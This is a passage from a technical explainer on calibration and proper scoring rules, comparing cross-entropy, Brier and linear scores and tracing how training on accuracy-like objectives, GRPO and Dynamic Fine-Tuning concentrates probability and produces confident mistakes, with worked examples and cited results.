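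The Brier loss in the table is the squared error on one of the two classes, which is half the sum over both, and lower values are better. It ranks the three models in the same order as cross-entropy, but B's Brier loss is only 17% higher than A's, while its cross-entropy is 90% higher. The two proper losses can also rank A and B differently. With 75 items right, B has a lower cross-entropy than A only if its confidence is between 0.75 and about 0.87, but its Brier loss stays lower up to 0.90. At a confidence of 0.88, for example, B would have a higher cross-entropy than A but a lower Brier loss.

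The linear score rewards overconfidence. It rises by 0.165 from A to B, but by only 0.045 from A to the recalibrated B, so nearly three quarters of the gain comes from exaggerated confidence. Training on the linear score pushes B's confidence from 0.75 to 0.99, which training on accuracy would not do by itself.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee lower refinement loss either. Suppose a third model predicts 40 of the items correctly with certainty and gives both classes 0.5 on the other 60, where a coin toss gets half of them right. Its accuracy is 70%, like A's, but its cross-entropy is only 0.416, because its probabilities show which predictions are reliable. Replacing this model with B would raise accuracy by five points but also increase refinement loss from 0.416 to 0.562, so B would have a worse cross-entropy even after perfect recalibration.

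### Overfitting with cross-entropy as the objective

Training on cross-entropy can also produce a model like B. With two classes, let *m* be the correct class's logit minus the other's for a given item. The loss on that item is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)). The model classifies the item correctly when *m* is positive, but the loss keeps falling toward zero as *m* grows. Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, training can reduce the loss further just by scaling up all the logits.

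On new data, larger logits also make the mistakes more confident. Suppose *m* is 3 for every training item and for 95% of new items, and −3 for the remaining 5%. The confidence is about 0.95 on every item, which matches the accuracy on new items. Doubling all the logits leaves that accuracy at 95% and lowers the training loss from 0.049 to 0.002, but raises the loss on new items from 0.199 to 0.302.

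Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported this pattern in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Test error and test cross-entropy both dropped sharply at epoch 250, when the learning rate was cut. Cross-entropy then began to rise while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

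The rise shows why a developer who watches only test error would keep training, but it does not show that training on a metric does harm, because that network was trained on cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues also found that calibration was worse in larger networks and in those with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the amount that was best for accuracy. They did not claim that either factor caused the poor calibration.

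In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and separated the test photographs it classified correctly from those it got wrong. After epoch 150, the average cross-entropy rose only because of the misclassified photographs, while the loss on the others kept falling. The predictive distributions became more concentrated in both groups, so the network was growing more confident whether or not it was right.

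They attribute this to growing weights, since the training loss could reach zero only if the weights became infinitely large. To support this, they compared the last-layer weights of a network trained with cross-entropy to those of networks trained with focal loss, which weakens the pressure to become more confident. The cross-entropy network's weights started out smaller but became larger than the others between epochs 150 and 250, as its calibration worsened. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

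Wrong labels in the training data make the problem worse. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from human annotators, including a set with about 40% wrong labels. The more wrong labels there were, the more cross-entropy overfitted relative to classification error. The temperature that best corrected the network rose during training, a sign of growing overconfidence, and applying it made cross-entropy follow classification error again.

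On the version with the most wrong labels, the network became less accurate as well as overconfident. Test error was lowest at about epoch 5 and then rose until about epoch 50. Temperature scaling cannot undo that rise, because it never changes the top class. But a network made by averaging the weights from all the epochs so far kept improving over the same period. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the original network was still learning useful patterns from the correctly labelled photographs while it memorised the wrongly labelled ones, and that averaging suppressed the effect of the memorised ones.

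### Choosing a checkpoint

If calibration loss and refinement loss reach their minimums at different epochs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation cross-entropy is a compromise between them. Berta and colleagues show this in a network trained on CIFAR-10, where calibration loss was already rising while refinement loss was still falling. They trained the network without weight decay to make the effect easier to see, so its size there is not typical.

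Their remedy is to ignore calibration until training is over. After each epoch, the developer fits a temperature on the validation data and records the cross-entropy after applying it, as an estimate of refinement loss. The developer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest estimate, together with its temperature. The table gives their test results on CIFAR-100 for two image networks, averaged over ten runs. Every checkpoint had temperature scaling applied, so the differences in cross-entropy are mostly differences in refinement.

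| Checkpoint with the best validation | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-18 cross-entropy | WideResNet accuracy | WideResNet cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.2% | 1.015 | 78.4% | 0.798 |
| Accuracy | 73.1% | 1.001 | 78.6% | 0.791 |
| Cross-entropy after temperature scaling | 73.0% | 0.983 | 78.5% | 0.771 |

Stopping on rescaled cross-entropy gave a final cross-entropy about 3% lower than stopping on raw cross-entropy, and accuracy hardly changed. Stopping on accuracy gave a final cross-entropy between the two. Accuracy is a rough stand-in for refinement, since it also ignores overconfidence, but it discards most of the information in the probabilities, which probably helps explain why stopping on it did so badly on many of the tabular datasets. On small tabular datasets the results were noisy for every criterion, and the advantage of rescaled cross-entropy became clear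 only at around 10,000 examples.

Stopping later does not always help, because refinement loss can reach its minimum before calibration loss does. Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression on two overlapping clouds of points, varying the penalty on large weights instead of the number of epochs. In this model, the direction of the weight vector determines how well it separates the classes, and its length determines how confident it is. Calibration loss is zero when the confidence matches the quality of the separation, but training does not ensure that they match at the penalty that gives the best separation. As the penalty decreased, calibration loss usually reached its minimum first if most features were about equally informative, as seems to happen with images. Refinement loss reached its minimum first if a few good features were hidden among many poor ones. Choosing the penalty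 by refinement loss lowered cross-entropy in both cases, by up to 25% where the two minimums were far apart.

A developer who needs only the metric has less reason to do any of this, since choosing by the metric often works well when training runs to its full length. Apicella and colleagues' results support this, but they scored only accuracy and two other metrics based on predicted labels, so their comparison doesn't show how the choice affected the probabilities.

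### When accuracy shows only part of a failure

A metric can also worsen along with cross-entropy and still understate the damage. In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) trained networks to mark shadows in aerial photographs of two US cities and tested them on a third. For comparison, they trained the same networks on photographs of the test city.

People often keep only the confident ones among such predictions, and Mittal and colleagues' measure reflects this. In each photograph, they ranked the pixels that were actually in shadow by the predicted probability of shadow. They calculated the error on the top 10%, the top 15% and so on up to all of them, and averaged the results. The move to an unfamiliar city raised this average by 0.136 when they scored each pixel as right or wrong, and by 0.315 when they used cross-entropy. They conclude that right-or-wrong scoring under-reported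 the calibration failure by a factor of 2.3.

The explanation is sound, because right-or-wrong scoring treats a correct pixel at 0.55 the same as a correct pixel at 0.99. The factor means little, because cross-entropy depends on the base of the logarithm. In bits instead of nats, the increase would be 0.454 and the factor 3.3. Cross-entropy on the shadow pixels also includes refinement loss, and the networks became worse at finding shadows, so not all of the 0.315 increase comes from miscalibration.

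Training on a metric did not cause this failure either. On unfamiliar streets and in unfamiliar light, the networks assigned too little probability to real shadows, whereas an overfitted network assigns too much probability to its mistakes. Temperature scaling with a temperature fitted on the two training cities made no detectable difference on average, and it made the results worse in 26 of 63 combinations of network, training method and city.

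### Telling the causes apart

Cross-entropy on held-out data can rise because of what the metric rewards, because of overfitting, or because the model has lost information. If the metric rewards exaggerated confidence, recalibration can repair the damage, but more data will not. More data does reduce overfitting, while lost information requires a different model or checkpoint.

Recalibrating on held-out data is the quickest way to detect lost information. If the recalibrated cross-entropy is no higher than the earlier model's, as with model B compared with model A, the rise was calibration loss. If it is higher, as when B replaces the model whose confidence scores identified the 40 items it was reliable on, the outputs have probably lost information about the classes.

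Recalibration doesn't separate the metric's incentive from overfitting, since both can produce the same overconfident outputs, but cross-entropy on the training data can help. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs like the blurry one, and the network cannot distinguish them. Training on the linear score moves its prediction for each from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) toward certainty that it shows a cat, so cross-entropy rises on the training photographs. An overfitting network instead learns to recognise individual photographs from accidental details, so its cross-entropy falls on the training data while rising on held-out data.

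This test fails if a network trained on the metric has also memorised its training labels, because its training cross-entropy will then be low as well. A more reliable test is a control run that trains the same network on the same data for the same number of steps, with cross-entropy as the objective. If the control shows the same rise, the metric is not needed to explain it.

| Cause | Cross-entropy on training data | Held-out cross-entropy after recalibration | Control trained on cross-entropy |
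|---|---|---|---|
| The metric's incentive | Rises, unless the network has memorised the labels | No higher than before | Does not show the rise |
| Overfitting that only inflates confidence | Falls | No higher than before | Shows the same rise |
| Loss of information | May rise or fall | Higher than before | Shows the rise only if the metric did not cause the loss |

Lux and colleagues included a control of this kind when they compared soft Dice with cross-entropy on medical images. Overfitting alone should have affected both networks, so the sixfold difference in cross-entropy on the retinal images points to the soft Dice loss. The rise that Guo and colleagues observed must have another cause, because they trained their network on cross-entropy.

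The causes often occur together, as they did in the networks trained on wrong labels, which became overconfident and also classified less well. Recalibration can then help estimate how much of the loss each cause accounts for, but the estimate is only as good as the recalibration. A single temperature cannot correct a model that systematically favours one class, so some calibration loss remains and looks like lost information. The held-out labels also have to come from the population on which the model is judged. In the shadow study, a temperature fitted on the training cities left the error in place, which could have led a developer to conclude that none of it was calibration loss.

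## Near-zero probabilities on the correct class

Cross-entropy has no upper limit for a single item, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of the mean. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 99 of 100 items. Together, those 99 items add 0.010 nats to the mean. The table shows the effect of the hundredth item. Its Brier column gives the squared error summed over two classes.

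| Probability on the correct class | Added to mean cross-entropy | Share of total cross-entropy | Added to mean Brier penalty | Lost from mean linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 70% | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 0.069 | 87% | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| One in a billion | 0.207 | 95% | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0 | infinite | all of it | 0.020 | 0.010 |

Between 0.001 and one in a billion, the cross-entropy from this item triples, while the Brier penalty and the linear score hardly change. A series in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the linear score leaves out:

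−ln *p* = (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 + (1 − *p*)³/3 + …

The first term is one minus the linear score. At *p* = 0.001 it is 0.999, and the whole series adds up to 6.908.

A model can give a low probability to the class that occurred and still be calibrated, as when it gives 0.001 to each of a thousand independent events and one of them happens. The probability is a mistake if it is too low for how often such events occur. If an event happens 1% of the time, predicting 0.001 gives a calibration loss of 0.014 nats per prediction, and predicting one in a billion gives 0.151.

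Items with a near-zero probability on the correct class also make cross-entropy hard to measure. If a model assigns the correct class a probability of one in a billion on one item in a thousand, these items add 0.021 nats to the true mean, but 37% of test sets with 1,000 items will contain none of them.

### The gradient on a confident mistake

Training on the linear score produces near-zero probabilities for the correct class when inputs that look alike have different labels. As training pushes the predicted probability of "cat" toward 1 for the blurry photographs, the probability of the correct class falls toward zero for the 40% that show a dog or a fox.

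The photographs of dogs and foxes do push in the opposite direction, but more weakly as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. Let *z* be the logit of the correct class and *p* its probability. The linear score is *p*, so its gradient with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*). The gradient of ln *p* is this divided by *p*, or 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.001 the gradients are 0.000999 and 0.999, so the linear score's is a thousand times smaller.

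Suppose the model assigns probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to every blurry photograph. The log score's gradient on the dog logit, averaged over the true labels, is 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29, which pushes the probability of dog strongly upward. The linear score's gradient is −0.003. The dog photographs contribute +0.003, but the cat photographs contribute −0.006, so training pushes the probability of dog even lower.

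If every input has one certain answer and the model can learn it, the same prediction is best under expected accuracy and cross-entropy. Jaeger and Geiger use this to derive cross-entropy from expected accuracy, noting that taking a logarithm does not move the optimum. This does not hold when the model has to give one distribution to photographs with different labels. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) makes a similar point about language models. A sufficiently flexible model that maximises any increasing function of the probability of a correct answer ends up with all its probability on correct answers.

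In practice, training may stop long before that. Suppose gradient ascent changes only the correct class's logit, at a rate equal to the gradient. Raising the class's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 8 units of time with the log score and about 1,013 with the linear score. Raising it from 0.000001 to 0.5 takes about 15 units with the log score and about a million with the linear score.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same weakness in terms of a target, the probability that training moves the model toward. With the log loss, the target for the observed word is 1, however low the model's current probability *p* for that word. Weighting the gradient by *p* changes the implied target to 2*p* − *p*², which is only about 0.002 when *p* is 0.001.

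A model trained on expected reward changes as slowly when it is almost certain of a wrong answer as when it is almost certain of the right one. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves this for a model that can succeed, make an error or choose a fallback with a partial reward. If one of these outcomes has probability *p*, the size of the gradient of the expected reward is at most a constant times 1 − *p*, even if that outcome is the error.

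*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compared two ways of training the same type of image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One used cross-entropy, and the other used REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for maximising expected reward, with the binary correctness reward. ImageNet's usual version has 1,000 classes, so an untrained network gives the correct one a probability of about 0.001. The network improved steadily with cross-entropy but made almost no progress with REINFORCE, even with many sampled answers per photograph.

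### Why GRPO's gradient is stronger

The factor of a thousand does not apply to GRPO, which divides reward differences by their standard deviation. With one correct answer, that standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so with many samples the gradient on the correct answer's logit becomes √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Davis and Recht show that GRPO then maximises roughly the arcsine of √*p* instead of *p*.

| *p* | Log score | Linear score | GRPO, many samples |
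|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| One in a billion | 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.00003 |

When the correct class has probability *p* = 0.001, GRPO's gradient is about 32 times smaller than the log score's. Raising *p* to 0.5 would take about 63 units of gradient-flow time with GRPO, compared with 8 with the log score and 1,013 with expected accuracy.

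Real training uses a few samples, and GRPO provides no learning signal from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the probability of a correct answer and *G* is the number of samples. With eight samples and *p* = 0.001, a correct answer appears in 0.8% of groups. If a problem comes up once per pass through the training data, its first group with a correct answer would take about 125 passes on average.

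When a correct answer appears, it has a large effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a GRPO step equals √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G* times the contrast between correct and incorrect answers, where *k* of the *G* answers in a group are correct. For one correct answer in eight, the multiplier is 0.33, about two thirds of its maximum of 0.5. The main problem at very low *p* is therefore that few groups contain a correct answer.

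Groups with no correct answer are common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), Feng, Jain and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, sampling 16 answers per problem. Nearly 45% of groups had no correct answer early in training, and about 35% had none at the end. A problem with a 5% success rate gives an all-wrong group 44% of the time, so the problems behind those groups did not necessarily all have near-zero success rates.

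*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that GRPO, and a related method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards, pushed success rates on individual problems toward 0 or 1. The paper's own method, whose gradient is closer to that of the log score, kept the rates spread out.

Training on other problems may still raise the probability of a correct answer on a problem that never produces a correct sample, because all problems share the network's weights. The formulas for a single logit leave out this effect, so they describe how little a problem contributes to its own recovery but don't predict how long recovery takes in a real network.

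### Language models trained on the linear score

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, introduced by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *On the Generalization of SFT*, trains language models with the linear score's gradient. Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises cross-entropy on example answers, one token at a time. Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies each token's log loss by the token's current probability, *p*, and treats that multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient of *p* ln *p* with the first *p* held constant is *p* times the gradient of ln *p*, which is the gradient of *p*.

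It raised accuracy considerably. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems for three of the five models they tested.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |

Wu and colleagues argue that standard fine-tuning gives unlikely tokens excessively large gradients and so overfits to them. The log loss's gradient with respect to the logits never exceeds 1, even at low probabilities. But unlikely tokens account for a much larger share of the total gradient under the log loss than under the linear score, and the accuracy gains suggest that reducing that share can help.

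After Dynamic Fine-Tuning, token probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and more tokens had very low probabilities than after standard fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found that these low-probability tokens were mostly connecting words and punctuation, which may matter little for solving a maths problem. *PriFT* (2026) reports the same split in one training example, where many tokens that started with a high probability soon approached 1, while many that started low stayed near 0.

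Low-probability tokens can also carry the content that fine-tuning should teach. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that weighting tokens by their probability suppresses unfamiliar biomedical terms along with unimportant variations in style.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, analysed what Dynamic Fine-Tuning converges to, assuming that each step holds the loss weights fixed and finds the best distribution for them. That distribution is proportional to the model's current probabilities times the data's probabilities. After *k* steps, the model's starting probabilities have been multiplied by the data's probabilities *k* times. As *k* grows, the probability of the data's most likely token approaches 1.

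In the blurry photograph example, one such step from the true probabilities changes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). After ten steps, dog has a probability of about 0.0005 and fox about three in a billion. Over those ten steps, expected cross-entropy rises from 0.90 to 4.26 nats, while the linear score rises from 0.46 to almost 0.60. In training runs, Hu and colleagues found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning rapidly increased the probability of the top token and moved the model much further from its starting point than standard fine-tuning did. These results show the concentration that the theory predicts, but not how much it increases cross-entropy on new text.

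### How probability ratios diverge

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) gives a theorem about this concentration. The theorem covers a model that chooses one outcome from a list, where each outcome *i* has a softmax probability *p*ᵢ and a fixed reward *r*ᵢ. Training maximises the expected reward, *r̄* = Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ.

Raising the logit of outcome *i* changes the expected reward at the rate *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*). The difference *r*ᵢ − *r̄* is the outcome's advantage, *a*ᵢ. Gradient ascent moves each logit at the rate *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, and the log of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is the difference between their logits. Therefore

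d/d*t* ln(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

The theorem also covers classifiers trained on the linear score, with the true probabilities as the rewards. For the blurry photograph, a model that starts at the true probabilities has an expected reward of 0.46. The logits of cat, dog and fox move at rates of 0.084, −0.048 and −0.036, so the log of the ratio of cat's probability to dog's grows at 0.132 per unit of time. Under the log score, all three rates would be zero.

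Sinha and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an outcome with a higher *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ gains probability, which raises its *p*ᵢ further. They conclude that ratios grow exponentially, that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable even when rewards are equal, and that entropy bonuses and KL penalties only delay it. The theorem is correct, but these conclusions go beyond what it proves.

With two outcomes, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0, the formula gives a growth rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the log ratio of their probabilities. This rate shrinks as *p* approaches 1, because the advantage of the winning outcome shrinks. The ratio itself ends up growing roughly in proportion to time, not exponentially. Starting from equal probabilities, it takes about 500 units of time to reach 999 to 1, and about 500,000 to reach a million to 1. Hu and colleagues get exponential growth only because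 they let each step run to its optimum. Common optimisers such as Adam enlarge small gradients, so real training could be faster than the formula implies.

If every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the exact gradient doesn't change the probabilities. The probabilities can then drift only through sampling noise. In basic REINFORCE, each sampled outcome becomes more likely, so one outcome can gain probability by chance. GRPO avoids this drift because a group with equal rewards produces no update.

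The probabilities of two equally good outcomes do move apart if there is also a worse one. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has 0.2. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the more probable one gains faster. When the wrong answer has fallen to 0.001, the formula gives the correct answers probabilities of about 0.904 and 0.095. The second has lost two thirds of its probability despite being correct, and it keeps falling more slowly after that. If the reference label is that answer, cross-entropy rises even though the model has become more accurate.

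A KL penalty increases the loss as the model moves away from a reference model. This changes the optimum rather than only delaying collapse, so every outcome with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps some probability. An entropy bonus also keeps probabilities above zero at the optimum. If the penalty or bonus is too weak, these probabilities can still be tiny.

Sinha and colleagues tested a remedy that divides each answer's reward by how often the answer appears in its group. They trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model on puzzles with many valid answers, giving a reward of 1 for each valid answer, and measured what share of the valid answers the model produced when sampled repeatedly.

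| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Both methods used a KL penalty, so the reward made a large difference at that penalty's strength. Because the comparison has no figures for the model before training, it doesn't show how many valid answers GRPO pushed toward zero probability and how many the model would never have produced anyway.

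### Mean and median cross-entropy

*When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a small share of tokens raised mean cross-entropy while the model's output stayed about as good or improved. The cases show how a few near-zero probabilities can raise the mean, but neither involved training on an evaluation metric, so they are not evidence that such training produces near-zero probabilities.

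In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, was fine-tuned on 120 invented facts. Each fact was written as 30 questions, 20 for training and 10 for testing. Mean cross-entropy on the test answers was lowest at epoch 4, at 0.216 nats, and rose by 60% to 0.346 by epoch 12. The median loss fell close to zero and stayed there, but the 95th percentile rose from about 1.0 to 1.5.

Between epochs 5 and 12, the failure rate rose from 12.4% to 15.2% when the model always chose its most likely next token, so failures became about 23% more common. The 60% rise in cross-entropy exaggerated the decline in accuracy but was in the right direction.

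The items with the highest losses were mostly fill-in-the-blank sentences. In one about what floats above an invented place, the model assigned the correct name a very low probability and ranked a question mark above it. The model had learned the fact, since it answered other questions about it correctly. Cross-entropy also rose on the items that the model answered correctly, from 0.202 at epoch 4 to 0.322 at epoch 12.

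The other case was distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. The teacher had about 34 million parameters and had learned to write simple children's stories, and the students had the same architecture. One student learned from the teacher's full distribution over the next token, and the others from only its top 40, 15 or 5 tokens, with those probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated continuations of 200 story openings on a scale of 1 to 5.

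| Model | Mean cross-entropy | Median | 95th percentile | Tokens with a loss above 10 nats | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 0.4% | 2.01 |
| Student, full distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 0.6% | 1.92 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 1.6% | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.9% | 2.06 |

The top-5 student had a worse mean but a better median and a better rating than the student trained on the full distribution. The difference in ratings between the two students was statistically significant, but the difference between the top-5 student and the teacher was not. The pattern was the same with a different architecture, though the ratings differed less.

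A loss above 10 nats means that the student gave the correct token a probability below about 1 in 22,000. The top-5 student has losses this high on 2.9% of tokens, and they contribute at least 0.29 nats to its mean loss, which is more than the whole gap between it and the student trained on the full distribution. These losses occur because the training target gives zero probability to every token outside the teacher's top five, and a student that matched the target exactly would do the same.

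Most of these near-zero probabilities were left over from early training. Between steps 25,000 and 250,000, the top-5 student's median loss fell by 27%, but its 95th-percentile loss fell by only 4% and its 99th-percentile loss rose by 2%.

Guo, Dennis and colleagues argue that the median can be a better guide to quality than the mean. Across 15 checkpoints of the teacher and students, the median's correlation with the ratings was −0.94, compared with −0.22 for the mean. Across 18 checkpoints trained without distillation, the two correlated equally well with the ratings. They recommend reporting the mean, median and 95th percentile together, and still prefer the mean for judging likelihood or the calibration of rare tokens.

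The median succeeded partly because the models sampled only from their 40 most likely tokens, at a temperature that favoured the likelier ones. A story continuation therefore never contains a token that the model considers almost impossible. Cross-entropy also depends on the probabilities the model gives to tokens that someone else chose, including those it would never write. That difference may not matter for generating stories, but it matters to anyone who uses the model to judge how likely a given text is.

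The median loss is not a proper score either. Of photographs like the blurry one, 60% show cats, so reporting the true probabilities gives a median loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats. Reporting cat with certainty reduces the median to zero, although the loss on the other 40% is infinite. Like the linear score, the median can reward exaggerated confidence, and it can hide confident mistakes on almost half of the items.

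Selecting by the median also gave the wrong checkpoint in the fact-learning experiment. The median was lowest at epoch 12, where accuracy was 84.8%, while the mean and the 95th percentile both pointed to epoch 4, which had the best accuracy at 87.7%. But the 95th percentile can also miss changes that affect fewer than 5% of items. It would not change if the probability on the correct class fell from 0.1 to one in a billion for one item in a hundred. Counting the items where this probability is below 0.001 would catch that change without letting one item dominate the result.

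### Flooring and clipping probabilities

One simple way to limit the damage is to mix the model's distribution with a uniform one, which keeps probabilities from falling too low. With ten classes and a 1% mixture, each probability *p* becomes 0.99*p* + 0.001. This caps the loss on any item at about 6.9 nats and raises it by at most about 0.01 nats. If the model gave the correct class a probability of one in a billion on one item in a hundred, mixing would reduce those items' contribution to the mean loss from 0.207 to 0.069 nats. Mixing doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

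The best floor depends on how often the model is wrong when it is nearly certain. Suppose a two-class model assigns probability 1 to its top class and is wrong 1% of the time. Moving a small part of that probability to the other class gives the following results.

| Probability given to the other class | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.127 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 0.070 |
| One in a billion | 0.207 |
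| 0 | infinite |

The minimum is at 0.01, the actual error rate. A floor chosen on held-out data is therefore a crude form of recalibration.

Mixing in a uniform distribution works poorly for language models. With 100,000 possible tokens, a 1% mixture adds only one in ten million to each token's probability, and the loss can still reach 16 nats. Mixing in 1% of an earlier checkpoint's distribution gives a better guarantee. The loss on any token is then at most 4.6 nats higher than the earlier checkpoint's and at most 0.01 nats higher than the new model's.

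Evaluation software may replace a probability of zero with a tiny number to avoid an infinite loss. This clipping changes the score but not the model's probabilities. If the model gives the correct class zero probability on one item in a hundred, those items add 0.345 nats to the mean loss when the replacement is 10⁻¹⁵, but only 0.161 when it is 10⁻⁷. The same model can therefore get different scores depending on a software setting.

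A clipped log score is also no longer proper. If the software counts every probability below 0.001 as 0.001 without reducing the others, a model can assign zero to a rare class, be scored as if it had assigned 0.001, and move the freed probability to another class. With two classes, this improves the expected score whenever the rare class's true probability is below about 0.0027.

Clipping the loss during training makes it harder for the model to recover from confident mistakes, because the loss is constant and its gradient is zero when the correct class's probability, *p*, is below the clipping point. Mixing a uniform distribution into the predictions during training leaves some gradient, but when *p* is far below the floor set by the mixing, the gradient shrinks in proportion to *p*, as it does with the linear score.

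*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* caps the loss differently, by keeping only the first *T* terms of the series for −ln *p*. One term gives the linear score, and infinitely many give the log score. At *p* = 0.001, using 8 terms makes the gradient about 8 times as large as the linear score's, and using 128 makes it about 120 times as large. The full log score makes it 1,000 times as large. Each additional term requires another sampled answer per problem, so a larger gradient on the least likely answers takes more computation.

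## Probability mass shifted toward one class

Probability can shift toward one class within each prediction or across a whole dataset, and either shift can happen without the other. Concentration moves each prediction toward its own top class, which may be cat for one photograph and fox for the next. Class skew raises the probability of one class over the dataset as a whole, so that, for example, the average predicted probability of fox exceeds the share of photographs that show foxes.

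### An example of each

Suppose three kinds of blurry photograph are equally common. The first kind shows a cat with probability 0.6, a dog with 0.3 and a fox with 0.1. The second shows a dog with probability 0.6, a fox with 0.3 and a cat with 0.1. The third shows a fox with probability 0.6, a cat with 0.3 and a dog with 0.1. Each class therefore makes up a third of the dataset.

A concentrated model gives 0.98 to each photograph's top class and 0.01 to each of the others. A skewed model reports the true probabilities except on the first kind of photograph, where it swaps the probabilities of dog and fox and reports 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

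| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Average entropy | Average probability of fox | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.898 | 0.333 | 0.898 |
| Concentrated | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 1.854 |
| Skewed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.898 | 0.400 | 0.971 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so it detects neither change.

Average entropy measures how widely the predictions spread their probability across classes. Here it drops from 0.898 to 0.112, so the predictions have become more concentrated. Lower entropy can be justified, but an average entropy far below the cross-entropy is a sign of overconfidence, because the two are equal for a calibrated model.

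Class skew is the average predicted probability of a class minus its actual share. For the skewed model it is +0.067 for fox and −0.067 for dog, while for the concentrated model it is zero for every class. ECE does not detect this skew because it uses only the top class, where the skewed model's confidence and accuracy are both 0.60.

The average has to come from the predicted probabilities, not the predicted labels. If every patient has a 22% risk, a calibrated model has zero class skew even though it labels nobody positive at a cut-off of 0.5.

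### Peakier translation models

Early evidence of probability mass concentrating came from machine translation. The usual metric, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. BLEU has no usable gradient, so researchers trained on it with reinforcement learning.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English model with cross-entropy and then with REINFORCE on a BLEU reward. The average entropy of its next-token distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the second stage with a constant reward of 1, BLEU rose to 30.72. They suspected that much of the gain came from peakier distributions rather than from the reward.

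Sampling noise in REINFORCE can make a model peakier even when the reward is constant, because most of the sampled tokens were already likely. In a simulation with 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model, one step with a constant reward lowered average entropy from 2.90 to 2.85.

Choshen and colleagues also simulated an informative reward of 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most likely, and 0 for the rest. The correct token became the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In the real model, when the correct token was not ranked first, it was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

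Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that Choshen and colleagues had tested reinforcement learning where there was little left to learn. Kiegeland and Kreutzer continued training one model on the same kind of text as before, and adapted a second model, trained on a different collection, to that same text. The table shows the results for the second model.

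| Further training | Rise in the top token's average probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 115% | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 89% | 22.62 |
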